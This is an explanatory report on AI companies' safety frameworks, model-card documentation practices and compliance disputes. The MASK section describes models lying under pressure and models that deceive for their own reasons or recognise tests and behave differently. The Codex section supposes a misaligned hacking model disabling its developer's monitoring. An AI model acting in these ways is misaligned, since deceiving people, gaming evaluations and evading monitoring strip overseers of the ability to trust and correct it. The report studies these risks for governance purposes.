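Risk analysis is harder to borrow. No company states the risk it will accept as both a severity and a probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. To apply such a limit, someone would have to estimate how likely a particular model is to contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened. Stelling and colleagues think the methods for doing this may not exist yet, in which case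 an adopter has no good method to copy.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't excuse every omission, because some companies removed more precise wording that they already had. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its rate in 2020–2024. In the next edition, it wrote only of "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also merged two separate thresholds for cyberattacks into one and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised a standing effort to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed. Nine of the twelve companies now score zero for such a commitment, and the other three score at most 10%. The earlier wording may have turned out to be badly chosen, but companies can't still be waiting for someone to invent methods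 they have already written down.

The same contrast between borrowed methods and those developed in-house appears in how companies treat risks. Amazon scores 74% for its description of how it protects its models from theft, which runs to nearly three pages and names its encryption standards. No company scores above 40% for its safeguards against misuse. Security teams could draw on decades of work in ordinary computing, but people writing filters for dangerous biology questions had little to start from.

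Several low scorers wrote individual parts very well. Naver scores 90% both for saying when it will repeat its tests and for giving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. But it describes no measures against theft, and its total score is 10%. Cohere, in last place, has the clearest process for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. An adopter can evidently copy one good part of a framework without the parts around it. Retesting on schedule is much less useful if the framework doesn't say what protection the model must have when the result is bad.

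### What G42's third place means

The graders helped G42 write its framework, and its scores are highest where one would expect an adviser to be useful. G42 scores 38% on governance, and only Anthropic scores higher. It scores 90% each for naming the four posts that make up its governance board, promising a yearly outside audit, letting employees report breaches anonymously, and stating how well it must protect a model at each level of capability.

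G42 still scored only 24% in total, less than half of the peer ceiling, even though the organisation behind the benchmark had advised it. G42 may have turned down some of the advice, or the advisers may not have known how to write the harder parts either. For instance, G42 defines its safeguards against misuse in detail for the first three of its four levels, but not for the fourth, which would apply to the most dangerous models.

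Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision comes from outside the group they call the frontier five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leading developers may have something to learn from the others. But the paper also cautions that companies like G42 can publish an ambitious document more easily, because a company whose models are far from dangerous is under less pressure to act on what it has written. Suppose a company promises to halt development when a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If its best model is years from that point, the promise requires no action today, but a company that expects to get there next spring could lose a product by keeping the same promise.

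Such an easy promise still has some value, because a rule written before anyone has money at stake may well be a better rule, and it will be awkward to delete later. But the two groups' scores aren't quite comparable, because a company outside the frontier gets full marks for a commitment it may never have to keep.

### Limits of scoring a text

The researchers scored only the frameworks. They left out model cards, research papers and anything the companies do internally, partly because large companies publish far more and would have had an advantage. As a result, a careful company with a short framework will score lower than a careless one with a long framework. The researchers also did not try to judge quality, so a company could set its capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having a threshold.

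Individual scores are also open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues report that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on the model. Yet the version of xAI's framework they assessed requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which looks very much like such a standard. They may have had a reason to count it under another heading. Either way, small differences between companies' scores are best treated as noise.

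The choice of benchmark matters more. Nuclear operators and airlines spent decades learning, largely from accidents, what belongs in a safety document. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and accept that AI may need practices that don't exist in those industries. If it does, the companies lost some marks for omitting things they didn't need, and a framework could contain something valuable that none of the 65 criteria covers.

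Finally, the scores are already somewhat old, since they cover Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version that dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and explained the decision at length. An adopter that had adopted the earlier text would now have a stricter policy than Anthropic's on that point. Adopters have to decide whether to follow such changes. If a developer gives its reasons, as Anthropic did, they can at least judge whether those reasons apply to them.

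The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. They had no fixed weights to apply, and a company's final grade in each area is the average of the experts' grades.

| Company | Grade for safety framework | Published framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
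| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | C- | Yes |
| xAI | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No |
| Z.ai | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The experts gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI published a framework and finished only one step higher, so in the experts' view the document added very little.

The index agrees with SaferAI's study about who is at the top, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators for this area and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, though its own experts did the grading. If the list leaves out something important, both assessments will miss it. The institute's experts placed Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta ahead by one point. The index covers none of the smaller adopters, such as G42,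 Magic, Naver and Cohere.

Mistral, which finished last overall, objected that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and change. Its objection is fair for some standard parts of a framework, because a developer can't filter the outputs of a model that runs on someone else's computer, or withdraw it after a bad test. But that makes testing before release more important, and a framework could cover those tests for both open and closed models.

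### The uses of "may"

When a framework has a heading but no commitment under it, the most common reason is discretionary language. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for highly capable models without committing to any particular one. Google DeepMind describes measures that its response to a dangerous model "may include". G42 will ask outside experts about its tests and safeguards "as deemed appropriate". Readers learn what each company has considered, but they can't predict from this wording what it will do.

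There are respectable reasons for flexible wording. Nobody knows which safeguards will work best on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a company that commits to one in detail may end up with the wrong safeguard because its policy requires it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible wording may be suitable if a framework is meant to help a company learn. It is much less suitable if regulators, customers and the public are meant to hold the company to the framework. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn.

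Phrases such as "as appropriate" are harder for an adopter to apply than for the company that wrote them. When Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses the phrase, it has staff who took part in the discussions behind it and have some idea of what would be appropriate. A company that copies the phrase does not get those discussions with it, and if nobody there can judge what is appropriate, the decision falls to whoever is in charge of the launch.

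Readers can also easily miss a commitment turning into an option, because the rest of the sentence may hardly change. xAI's framework has changed in this way several times.

### xAI's draft and its missing numbers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, from February 2025, has a table of six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, with a limit for each. The limits are placeholders. For a test of practical laboratory work with viruses, xAI wrote "X%" and gave 15% as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best AI models of January 2025 scored 35.4%.

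The example was therefore well below what existing models could do. So were the examples for three other tests, on biological weapons knowledge, cyberattack knowledge and practical hacking. For the remaining two, xAI gave the scores of human experts instead. If xAI had adopted these numbers, a version of Grok as capable as its rivals would have exceeded several limits from the start, unless safeguards stopped it from answering. xAI also wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" the results stay within the stated limits. With the table, that sentence comes close to a working if-then commitment.

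But the draft had two large loopholes. It applied only to models that xAI had not begun to develop, and it allowed xAI to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risk on a particular test. One of its examples was a model whose hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers. That exception is sensible in principle, but xAI didn't say who would weigh the benefits or how.

The draft offered five more example limits for the danger of losing control of a model. One concerned how often the model lies, and the other four concerned what it appears to value, such as whether it prefers outcomes that give it power over others and whether it would let people change its values. The draft contained eleven example numbers in all.

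xAI promised an updated version within three months. The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, about six months after the draft. Only one of the eleven numbers was still there. Five of the six tests of knowledge and skill remained among those that xAI uses, but without limits, and the tests of a model's values were gone. In July, between the two editions, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests were above the draft's example limits, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The timing is suggestive, but xAI had called the numbers examples from the beginning, and there is no evidence of why it dropped them.

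xAI also replaced the sentence about adequate safeguards with a statement that the need for certain safeguards "may depend on" a model's test results. The February version said that xAI "would immediately notify" the police or other authorities if it learned of an imminent catastrophe. The August version says it "may notify" them if it decides that this is warranted. Shutting down a system that materially and unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe went from a commitment to an option. xAI dropped a firm promise to have outside experts attack the model's safeguards before release.

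The August edition was worse than the draft in some ways but better in others. It names five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, at which xAI's models withhold detailed help, and it describes filters that screen for those subjects. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published account of its kind. xAI also added a rule, absent from the draft, that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

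The draft's six limits were based on a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. The limit that replaced them measures how often the model gives out restricted information, so a very knowledgeable model can pass by refusing. This limit is reasonable for a product that people reach only through xAI's own service, but it would give no protection if someone stole the model and trained the refusals away. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because xAI keeps its list of questions private.

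### The limit on lying

The only number that xAI kept from the draft concerns MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, a model might say that a phone's battery lasts eight hours when asked neutrally, but fourteen when told to act as a sales assistant who must not lose the customer. The model has lied, because it changed its answer under pressure. If it had believed the battery lasted fourteen hours and said so both times, it would have been wrong but honest.

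xAI requires a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% before release, so a model that lies in 49% of the test cases passes. xAI had given "<50%" as an example in its draft and then adopted it as the real threshold. It doesn't explain in either edition why it chose 50%.

Honesty is somewhat relevant to control, because people who supervise an AI system rely partly on what it tells them, and a model that readily lies is harder to supervise. MASK is also a public test with a clear result, so outsiders can check a claim about it, unlike claims about most thresholds in these documents.

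But MASK covers only a small part of the danger, because it measures whether a model lies when someone pushes it to. Fears of losing control mostly concern a model that deceives people for reasons of its own, and such a model might do very well on MASK, particularly if it recognised the test. xAI itself warns in the same edition that a system may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

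The threshold is also the same for every model, although an if-then commitment is supposed to tighten as capability rises. A weak chatbot that lies in 40% of cases is a nuisance, while a model that runs other software on its own and lies in 5% of cases could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. A developer can also improve the score without making the model more trustworthy. xAI tells its models not to deceive the user in the standing instructions they receive before each conversation. That may lower the rate in a test but leave the model just as likely to lie once someone removes the instruction.

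The tests of a model's values that xAI dropped addressed the actual worry more directly, though they may not have been good tests. xAI wrote in August that it and its peers find it difficult to build sound, realistic evaluations of this kind. That is a fair reason to leave out an unreliable number, but it doesn't explain why xAI used a limit on lying to cover the whole subject. xAI seems to have seen the problem, because it said it planned to add thresholds for other tests.

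### Two laws and no number

California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish a framework, led to the next edition. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, states near the beginning that it complies with the law. Much of the rest repeats the August text. The description of one biology test even contains a footnote and a page number from the August edition in the middle of a sentence, evidently because someone copied the text across a page break.

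Both thresholds and the plan to add others stayed the same, but the law brought some changes. xAI had previously concentrated on events with more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. It now used the legal definition, which has the same dollar figure but lowers the human toll to more than fifty people killed or seriously injured. xAI also said that it reviews test results before release and considers catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company. It introduced periodic audits, but assigned them to the same "risk owners" who are responsible for managing the risks.

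The Future of Life Institute seems to have reviewed this edition when it gave xAI a D. The institute found no procedure linking a missed threshold to a release decision, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". That description is fair, since the text makes one exception for beneficial models and another for trusted customers.

A new edition of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. It refers to the EU's Code of Practice, which asks its signatories for a specific kind of framework. In the footnotes, xAI credits the Code for some of the edition's terminology and for its choice of four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is new to this edition, which contains no numerical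 threshold for any of the four risks.

| Edition | Limits on dangerous knowledge and skill | Limit on answering restricted questions | Limit on lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Six placeholders with examples | None | Placeholder, with 50% as the example |
| August 2025 | None | Below 1 in 20 | Below 1 in 2 |
| December 2025 | None | Below 1 in 20 | Below 1 in 2 |
| June 2026 | None | None | None |

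xAI also removed the names of the tests, including MASK, and the five steps in making a weapon. It now refers to "a set of benchmarks" for cyberattacks and another for loss of control. It also dropped its promise that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. That promise had earned the August edition one of its highest marks in SaferAI's study.

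In other respects, the June edition is more detailed and makes firmer commitments than the earlier ones. xAI commits to a complete risk assessment at least once a year. It names the security standards it follows, whereas SaferAI had previously given it a zero for writing only that its standards were appropriate. It says it "will" send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires them. It has removed the exception for models whose benefits outweigh a bad test result. It also lists five kinds of analysis for each risk, including estimates of both the likelihood and the severity of harm. None of the twelve companies had included both estimates in a stated risk tolerance when SaferAI scored them.

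Yet much of this detail is optional. The tests of a model "may include" question sets, attacks by experts, simulations, studies of how much the model helps human volunteers, and other methods. xAI gathers background information through methods "such as" web searches, literature reviews, expert interviews and surveys. A company could use only the least demanding method from each list and still have done what it wrote. xAI had previously said it was building the safeguards into its models, but now says it does so "as appropriate".

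In the most important sentence of the June edition, xAI partly addresses the institute's complaint by committing to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This condition is stronger than anything on the subject in the August or December edition, but xAI doesn't define "acceptable". Its February 2025 rule was less firm but pointed to a table of numbers, which were unfinished. Sixteen months later, the June edition has no such table.

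xAI does mention "risk tiers" for each category, which its staff review before accepting a risk. Those tiers may well contain numbers, perhaps better ones than before, but xAI has not published them. Suppose that its next model lies in 60% of the cases on MASK. Under the August and December editions, anyone who saw the result could have said that the model had missed xAI's own standard for release. Under the June edition, only xAI can say.

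## Model cards and ethics checklists in AI teams

METR had a dozen safety frameworks to compare, but developers have published more than a million model cards. The largest collection is on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share an AI model for others to download. Most people who write these cards use a format that someone else designed. Because the cards are public and tend to have similar headings, researchers can count what adopters leave out.

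### What each section of a model card is for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards because people were discovering faults in AI models only after putting them into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She later helped show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem buyers would have found little about in the documentation.

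The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, each of which can help a prospective user make a decision.

| Section | What the developer records | What a user can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version it is | Whether this is the latest version, and whether a known bug affects it |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Whether to consider the model for this job at all |
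| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Which differences among their own users to check |
| Metrics | How the developer measured errors, and why that way | Whether the developer worried about the same mistakes |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on | Whether the test resembles their own setting |
| Training data | What the model learned from, or at least the mix of groups in it | Which biases to look for |
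| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Whether the model works well enough for the people it will affect |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | Whether to use it where health or safety is at stake |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups not tested and tests still needed | What to test before relying on it |

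Mitchell and colleagues completed a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed a higher share of smiles among men in general. Neither problem would have been visible in an overall error rate. They concluded that the model would be most useful where finding smiles matters more than confirming their absence, such as picking out "fun moments" from a set of pictures.

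Reporting results by group is a core component of a model card because a developer can't do it without testing the model on each group. An adopter who reports one overall figure instead still has a section on performance, but users can no longer see which groups the model performs poorly for.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they also recommended outside audits.

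### What developers leave out

Hugging Face encourages developers to write model cards and gives them guidance. It also displays each model's README, the general description file that comes with it, under the label "Model Card". *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) points out that the site doesn't check what the file contains. A developer who uploads two lines on how to install a model therefore has a model card in name, perhaps without having heard of the proposal.

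*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keyword searches to identify which of the usual sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
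| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, but far fewer described how well it worked or where it failed, which they would have had to find out. The evaluation sections that existed tended to give results for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. A keyword search will miss limitations mentioned under another heading, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

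Cards have since become more common. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found them for 60% of about 766,000 models in July 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found them for 67% of 1.86 million. But there is no sign that a larger share of cards discusses risk. *RiskRAG* searched for headings such as limitations, bias and misuse, and found at least one in only 14% of cards. The earlier study looked only for a limitations section, so the broader search should, if anything, have produced a higher figure.

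They also found that 96% of these risk sections were exact duplicates of the section in another card. Removing the copies left 2,672 different texts about risk from some 461,000 cards, or about one for every 170 cards.

A warning copied from another model's card may be true. Many developers on Hugging Face fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task, and the new model often inherits the old one's faults. For example, Rao and colleagues note that the language model DistilBERT shows gender and racial biases similar to those of BERT, the model it came from. But a copied warning can't cover anything that the further training changed, and the second developer is best placed to test for that.

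Laufer and colleagues traced which models were derived from which others and found that the original model's card is, on average, roughly twice as long as the derived model's. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Developers who adopt someone else's model thus tend to publish shorter cards, even when they have a detailed one to start from.

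*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a smaller sample of 100 cards, from models of various kinds and sizes, and found better documentation, with roughly 60% listing uses to avoid. The sample probably includes more well-known models than a random draw would, and Liang and colleagues found that the most popular models had fuller cards. Someone who uses only popular models will see better documentation than the averages suggest.

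### One field, three answers

Suppose a developer releases a model that sorts patients' messages to a clinic into urgent and routine. The developer could leave the limitations section of the model card blank, or it could write, "This model may reflect biases in its training data. Test it before any high-stakes use." It could also write, "The model misses 4% of urgent messages of ten words or more, and 30% of shorter ones."

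A clinic receives 300 messages a day, 100 of them shorter than ten words. Thirty are urgent, 10 of them short and 20 longer. From the third answer, the clinic's manager can work out that the model would miss about 3.8 urgent messages a day, 3 short and 0.8 longer. If a nurse reads all the short messages and the model sorts the rest, the expected number missed falls to 0.8. The manager may decide that this is worth the nurse's time, or that 0.8 is still too many.

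The second answer is true of this model and almost any other, so it doesn't help anyone choose between models. It may be worse than the blank, which could at least prompt the manager to ask. Yet a keyword search would count the second and third answers as equally complete.

General warnings of this kind are common in the best-known cards. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections in cards for the 100 most downloaded models. Some disclaimers are useful because they rule out a particular use. Mitchell and colleagues gave, as one example, a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would be very informative for the clinic's manager.

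To write the third answer, the developer must have split its test results by message length. If nobody did that, better wording won't help.

### What developers gain from a fuller card

Lack of time is the main obstacle to documenting models, according to Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*. In April and May 2026 they surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 programmers who use them. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document more than four fifths of their models. Of those who answered a question about obstacles, almost two thirds said time pressure often or always got in the way, while only about 13% said the same of competitive concerns. The publishers were rating their own work, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. If people who care about documentation were more likely to reply, the 22% figure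 is too high.

Writing a model card takes less time than testing the model. For an experiment, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee with a research background write cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, which is enough time to gather what the developer has already published but hardly enough to test a model on several groups of people.

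The researchers uploaded the new cards in two batches, a week apart. They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change. In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second, of 16 models, they rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 48%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. That's possible, but because the larger batch showed no effect, the experiment is weak evidence that fuller cards attract users.

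Downloads are also an odd measure of a card's success, because a good limitations section will sometimes persuade a reader to choose a different model. The experiment tested whether a developer gains an audience by writing more, not whether the audience made better choices.

More recent data show the same link between long cards and popularity. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) studied 66,909 models in February 2026. The most downloaded tenth had cards with a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. This doesn't prove that long cards cause downloads, since a large organisation can attract users by its name and also pay someone to write the card. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to code and research papers. The study measured 31 features, but not whether a card states the model's limitations. A developer who wants more downloads could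 learn from it to add code examples, but would find no reason there to report where the model fails.

### Checklists and prompts

A team usually writes a model card when the model is finished. An ethics checklist can help earlier, while the team can still change the model. In 2020, Madaio, Wortman Vaughan, Stark and Wallach of Microsoft Research designed a checklist for fairness, meaning whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they interviewed practitioners and developed the list with them over several rounds. They wanted to know how teams already looked for unfairness, what people hoped for and feared from a checklist, and how it might fit into their organisations.

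An organisation that downloads a finished checklist may not know who on its staff should answer a given question, or when in a project the answer could still make a difference.

Madaio and colleagues also recognised that a procedure alone can't settle conflicts between values. For example, a bank may be able to treat two groups of applicants more equally only by accepting more bad loans. A checklist can get the team to discuss that choice, but a tick beside "fairness considered" doesn't record what they decided or why.

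Fairness toolkits are software packages that measure whether a model's errors fall more heavily on one group. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked in the title of a paper whether such toolkits amount to "a checkbox culture". A developer may run the calculation, get an acceptable number and consider the matter closed. But a toolkit can only compare groups that the data identify. If a company's hiring records don't mention disability, the software can't detect that the model rejects disabled applicants.

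Prompting data scientists to document a model while they are developing it may help. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It prompts them to complete the sections of a model card during development, particularly those on ethics, and helps them check and update those sections. In a laboratory study with 16 people, Bhat and colleagues found that data scientists who had the tool adopted better documentation practices and thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and the setting in which people would use the model.

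This is the most direct evidence here that a prompt can improve the thinking behind a form. It makes sense, because someone who is still working on the code can run another test when a question exposes a gap. But 16 people is a small group, and participants in a laboratory have no release date to meet and know that researchers are watching. The same prompt might get much less attention from a busy team that has already seen it many times.

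### The value of a visible blank

Even a poor model card is useful, because a heading helps readers notice when something is missing. Rao and colleagues found that 86% of cards had no section on risk, an omission they could report only because people expect a model card to cover risk.

In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, some users reported looking for missing information in research papers and code repositories, testing the model themselves, or switching to another. One avoided using a model in anything close to a finished product if important questions remained unanswered.

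A blank can also mislead, since the developer may have put the information elsewhere. Ajibode and colleagues asked where 20 kinds of information belong, and publishers and users gave significantly different answers for 16 of them. Part of this disagreement is only about names. For example, many publishers said they put test results in the README, while many users looked for them in the model card, but these are the same file on Hugging Face.

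A more serious problem with relying on blanks is that six out of seven cards have no section on risk, so a missing section doesn't distinguish a careless developer from a typical one. Users in the survey favoured a mandatory template, which would make an omission stand out more. Publishers, who would have to fill it in, preferred standard model names and version numbers. A mandatory template would also give a hurried developer a reason to paste in the stock sentence, which would hide the omission without telling the reader anything about the model's risks.

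### Cards that software fills in

Software has generated parts of model cards for years. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, 542 appeared to come from tools that train a model and then generate part of its card. This does little harm, since a program can record a model's emissions at least as well as a person can.

Language models can now draft the other sections as well. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) introduced CardGen, which fills in a card from the developer's research paper and code repository. This can save time and gather scattered information, but CardGen will have no result to report if the developer never tested the model on short messages.

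Rao and colleagues' tool, RiskRAG, can also suggest risks that the developer never mentioned. It uses a description of the model to search for similar models' cards and for real incidents in a public database. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then turns the results into a list of risks and possible remedies. RiskRAG ranks a risk higher if it affects more of the model's likely uses or has already caused harm.

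The researchers compared its suggestions with the risks listed in 215 popular cards. When it drew on ten similar cards for each model, it recovered about 75% of the listed risks, but only about 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The researchers also read the results for the ten most downloaded models. They found that most of the suggestions were relevant and that the original cards had missed many of them. Other suggestions repeated one another or concerned uses of a different model. This test left out a later step that removes some of those.

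People who read the reports seemed to benefit. Rao and colleagues asked 50 AI developers to write to a manager requesting approval for a model that would help screen job applicants, and 74% preferred to work from a RiskRAG report rather than the original card. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between two models. With RiskRAG, they gave better reasons for their choice and were more cautious. The tasks were invented, but the studies at least tested whether a document changes a decision, which counting completed sections does not do.

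It is unclear how automatically drafting a model card affects the person who is supposed to write it. Mitchell and colleagues thought that working through the ethical questions was worthwhile even when it produced no precise solution. A developer who receives a finished draft might notice an unfamiliar risk and test for it, or might accept the draft and move on. Given how little time publishers say they have, the second seems more likely. Bhat and colleagues deliberately left the writing to the data scientist, partly because automatically generated text inevitably introduces errors and biases.

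RiskRAG also depends on people who did the work themselves, since its suggestions come largely from those 2,672 distinct texts. It might well suggest a warning that the clinic's model could perform worse on unusual messages. It couldn't supply the 4% and the 30%, because nobody would have measured them. But the limitations section would no longer be empty, so the clinic's manager would have less reason to ask about the model's limitations.

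## Whether companies do what their frameworks say

Even a complete framework protects people only if the company follows it. Most of the public evidence is about whether companies follow frameworks they wrote themselves. It is only indirect evidence about companies that adopt another developer's framework, and it could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how well those companies comply.

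A company that wrote its own framework usually still employs some of the people who chose the wording. If it doesn't follow its own rules, a smaller company that adopted them may well do worse. But the best-known disputes over compliance involve developers of the most capable models, and these developers are under more pressure to break their own rules than most adopters are.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

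Sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more later that year, and Apple in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights, label AI-generated sound and images, and report what their models could and couldn't do. The nine later signers are somewhat like adopters, because most of the text already existed when they signed.

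Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if these documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average company earned 16 of the 30 points, or 53%. OpenAI earned the most, with 25 (83%), and Apple the fewest, with 4 (13%).

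Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, where the average score was 92%. Half of them had no models that produce either, so they could get full marks without having anything to label. The eight that did have such models still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

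Results for single questions varied even more.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses to avoid | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks that the commitments name | 2 |
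| Give its trust and safety team real power | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All sixteen companies told customers what their models can do, which isn't surprising because it is good marketing. All sixteen also got the point for belonging to a forum, because they were all members of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. But Wang and colleagues found evidence of only seven companies belonging to a forum that shared information about risks, so the other nine may have done no more than join one.

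A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence of action. Just one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail, so some companies probably deserved more points. Others may have deserved fewer, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. For example, Meta got its child-protection point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did, since they may have been doing these things already.

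The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Cohere (43%) and NVIDIA (50%), which now have safety frameworks, were in the September group. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments fitted the first group's business better. For instance, some signatories promised to protect model weights even though they largely don't develop models. If this explanation is right, some companies fail to keep borrowed promises because the promises never suited them.

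The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their answers, partly because the commitments were vague. OpenAI had a similar difficulty interpreting its own framework in February 2026, though a company should have less trouble knowing what its own framework means.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning it could remove obstacles that now limit how many attacks hackers can carry out. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached this level, but took this step because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. Up to this point, the framework had worked as intended.

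The dispute was about what OpenAI then had to do. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risk each capability threshold creates and the safeguards it calls for. For High cyber capability, these include protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, and if it is also good at hacking, it might disable the systems the developer uses to monitor it. For release to customers, the same row requires safeguards against misuse.

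The list of safeguards contains no further condition. But in the neighbouring column, OpenAI said the risk of a model escaping its controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI did not claim to have the misalignment safeguards in place. It explained in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring was not good enough for the formal safeguards report that would cover internal deployment. If the rule applied, OpenAI fell short of it by its own account.

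The Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns over AI companies' conduct, accused OpenAI of breaking the rule. The accusation had legal weight because California's frontier AI law, which had come into force in January, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

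OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the wording, "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

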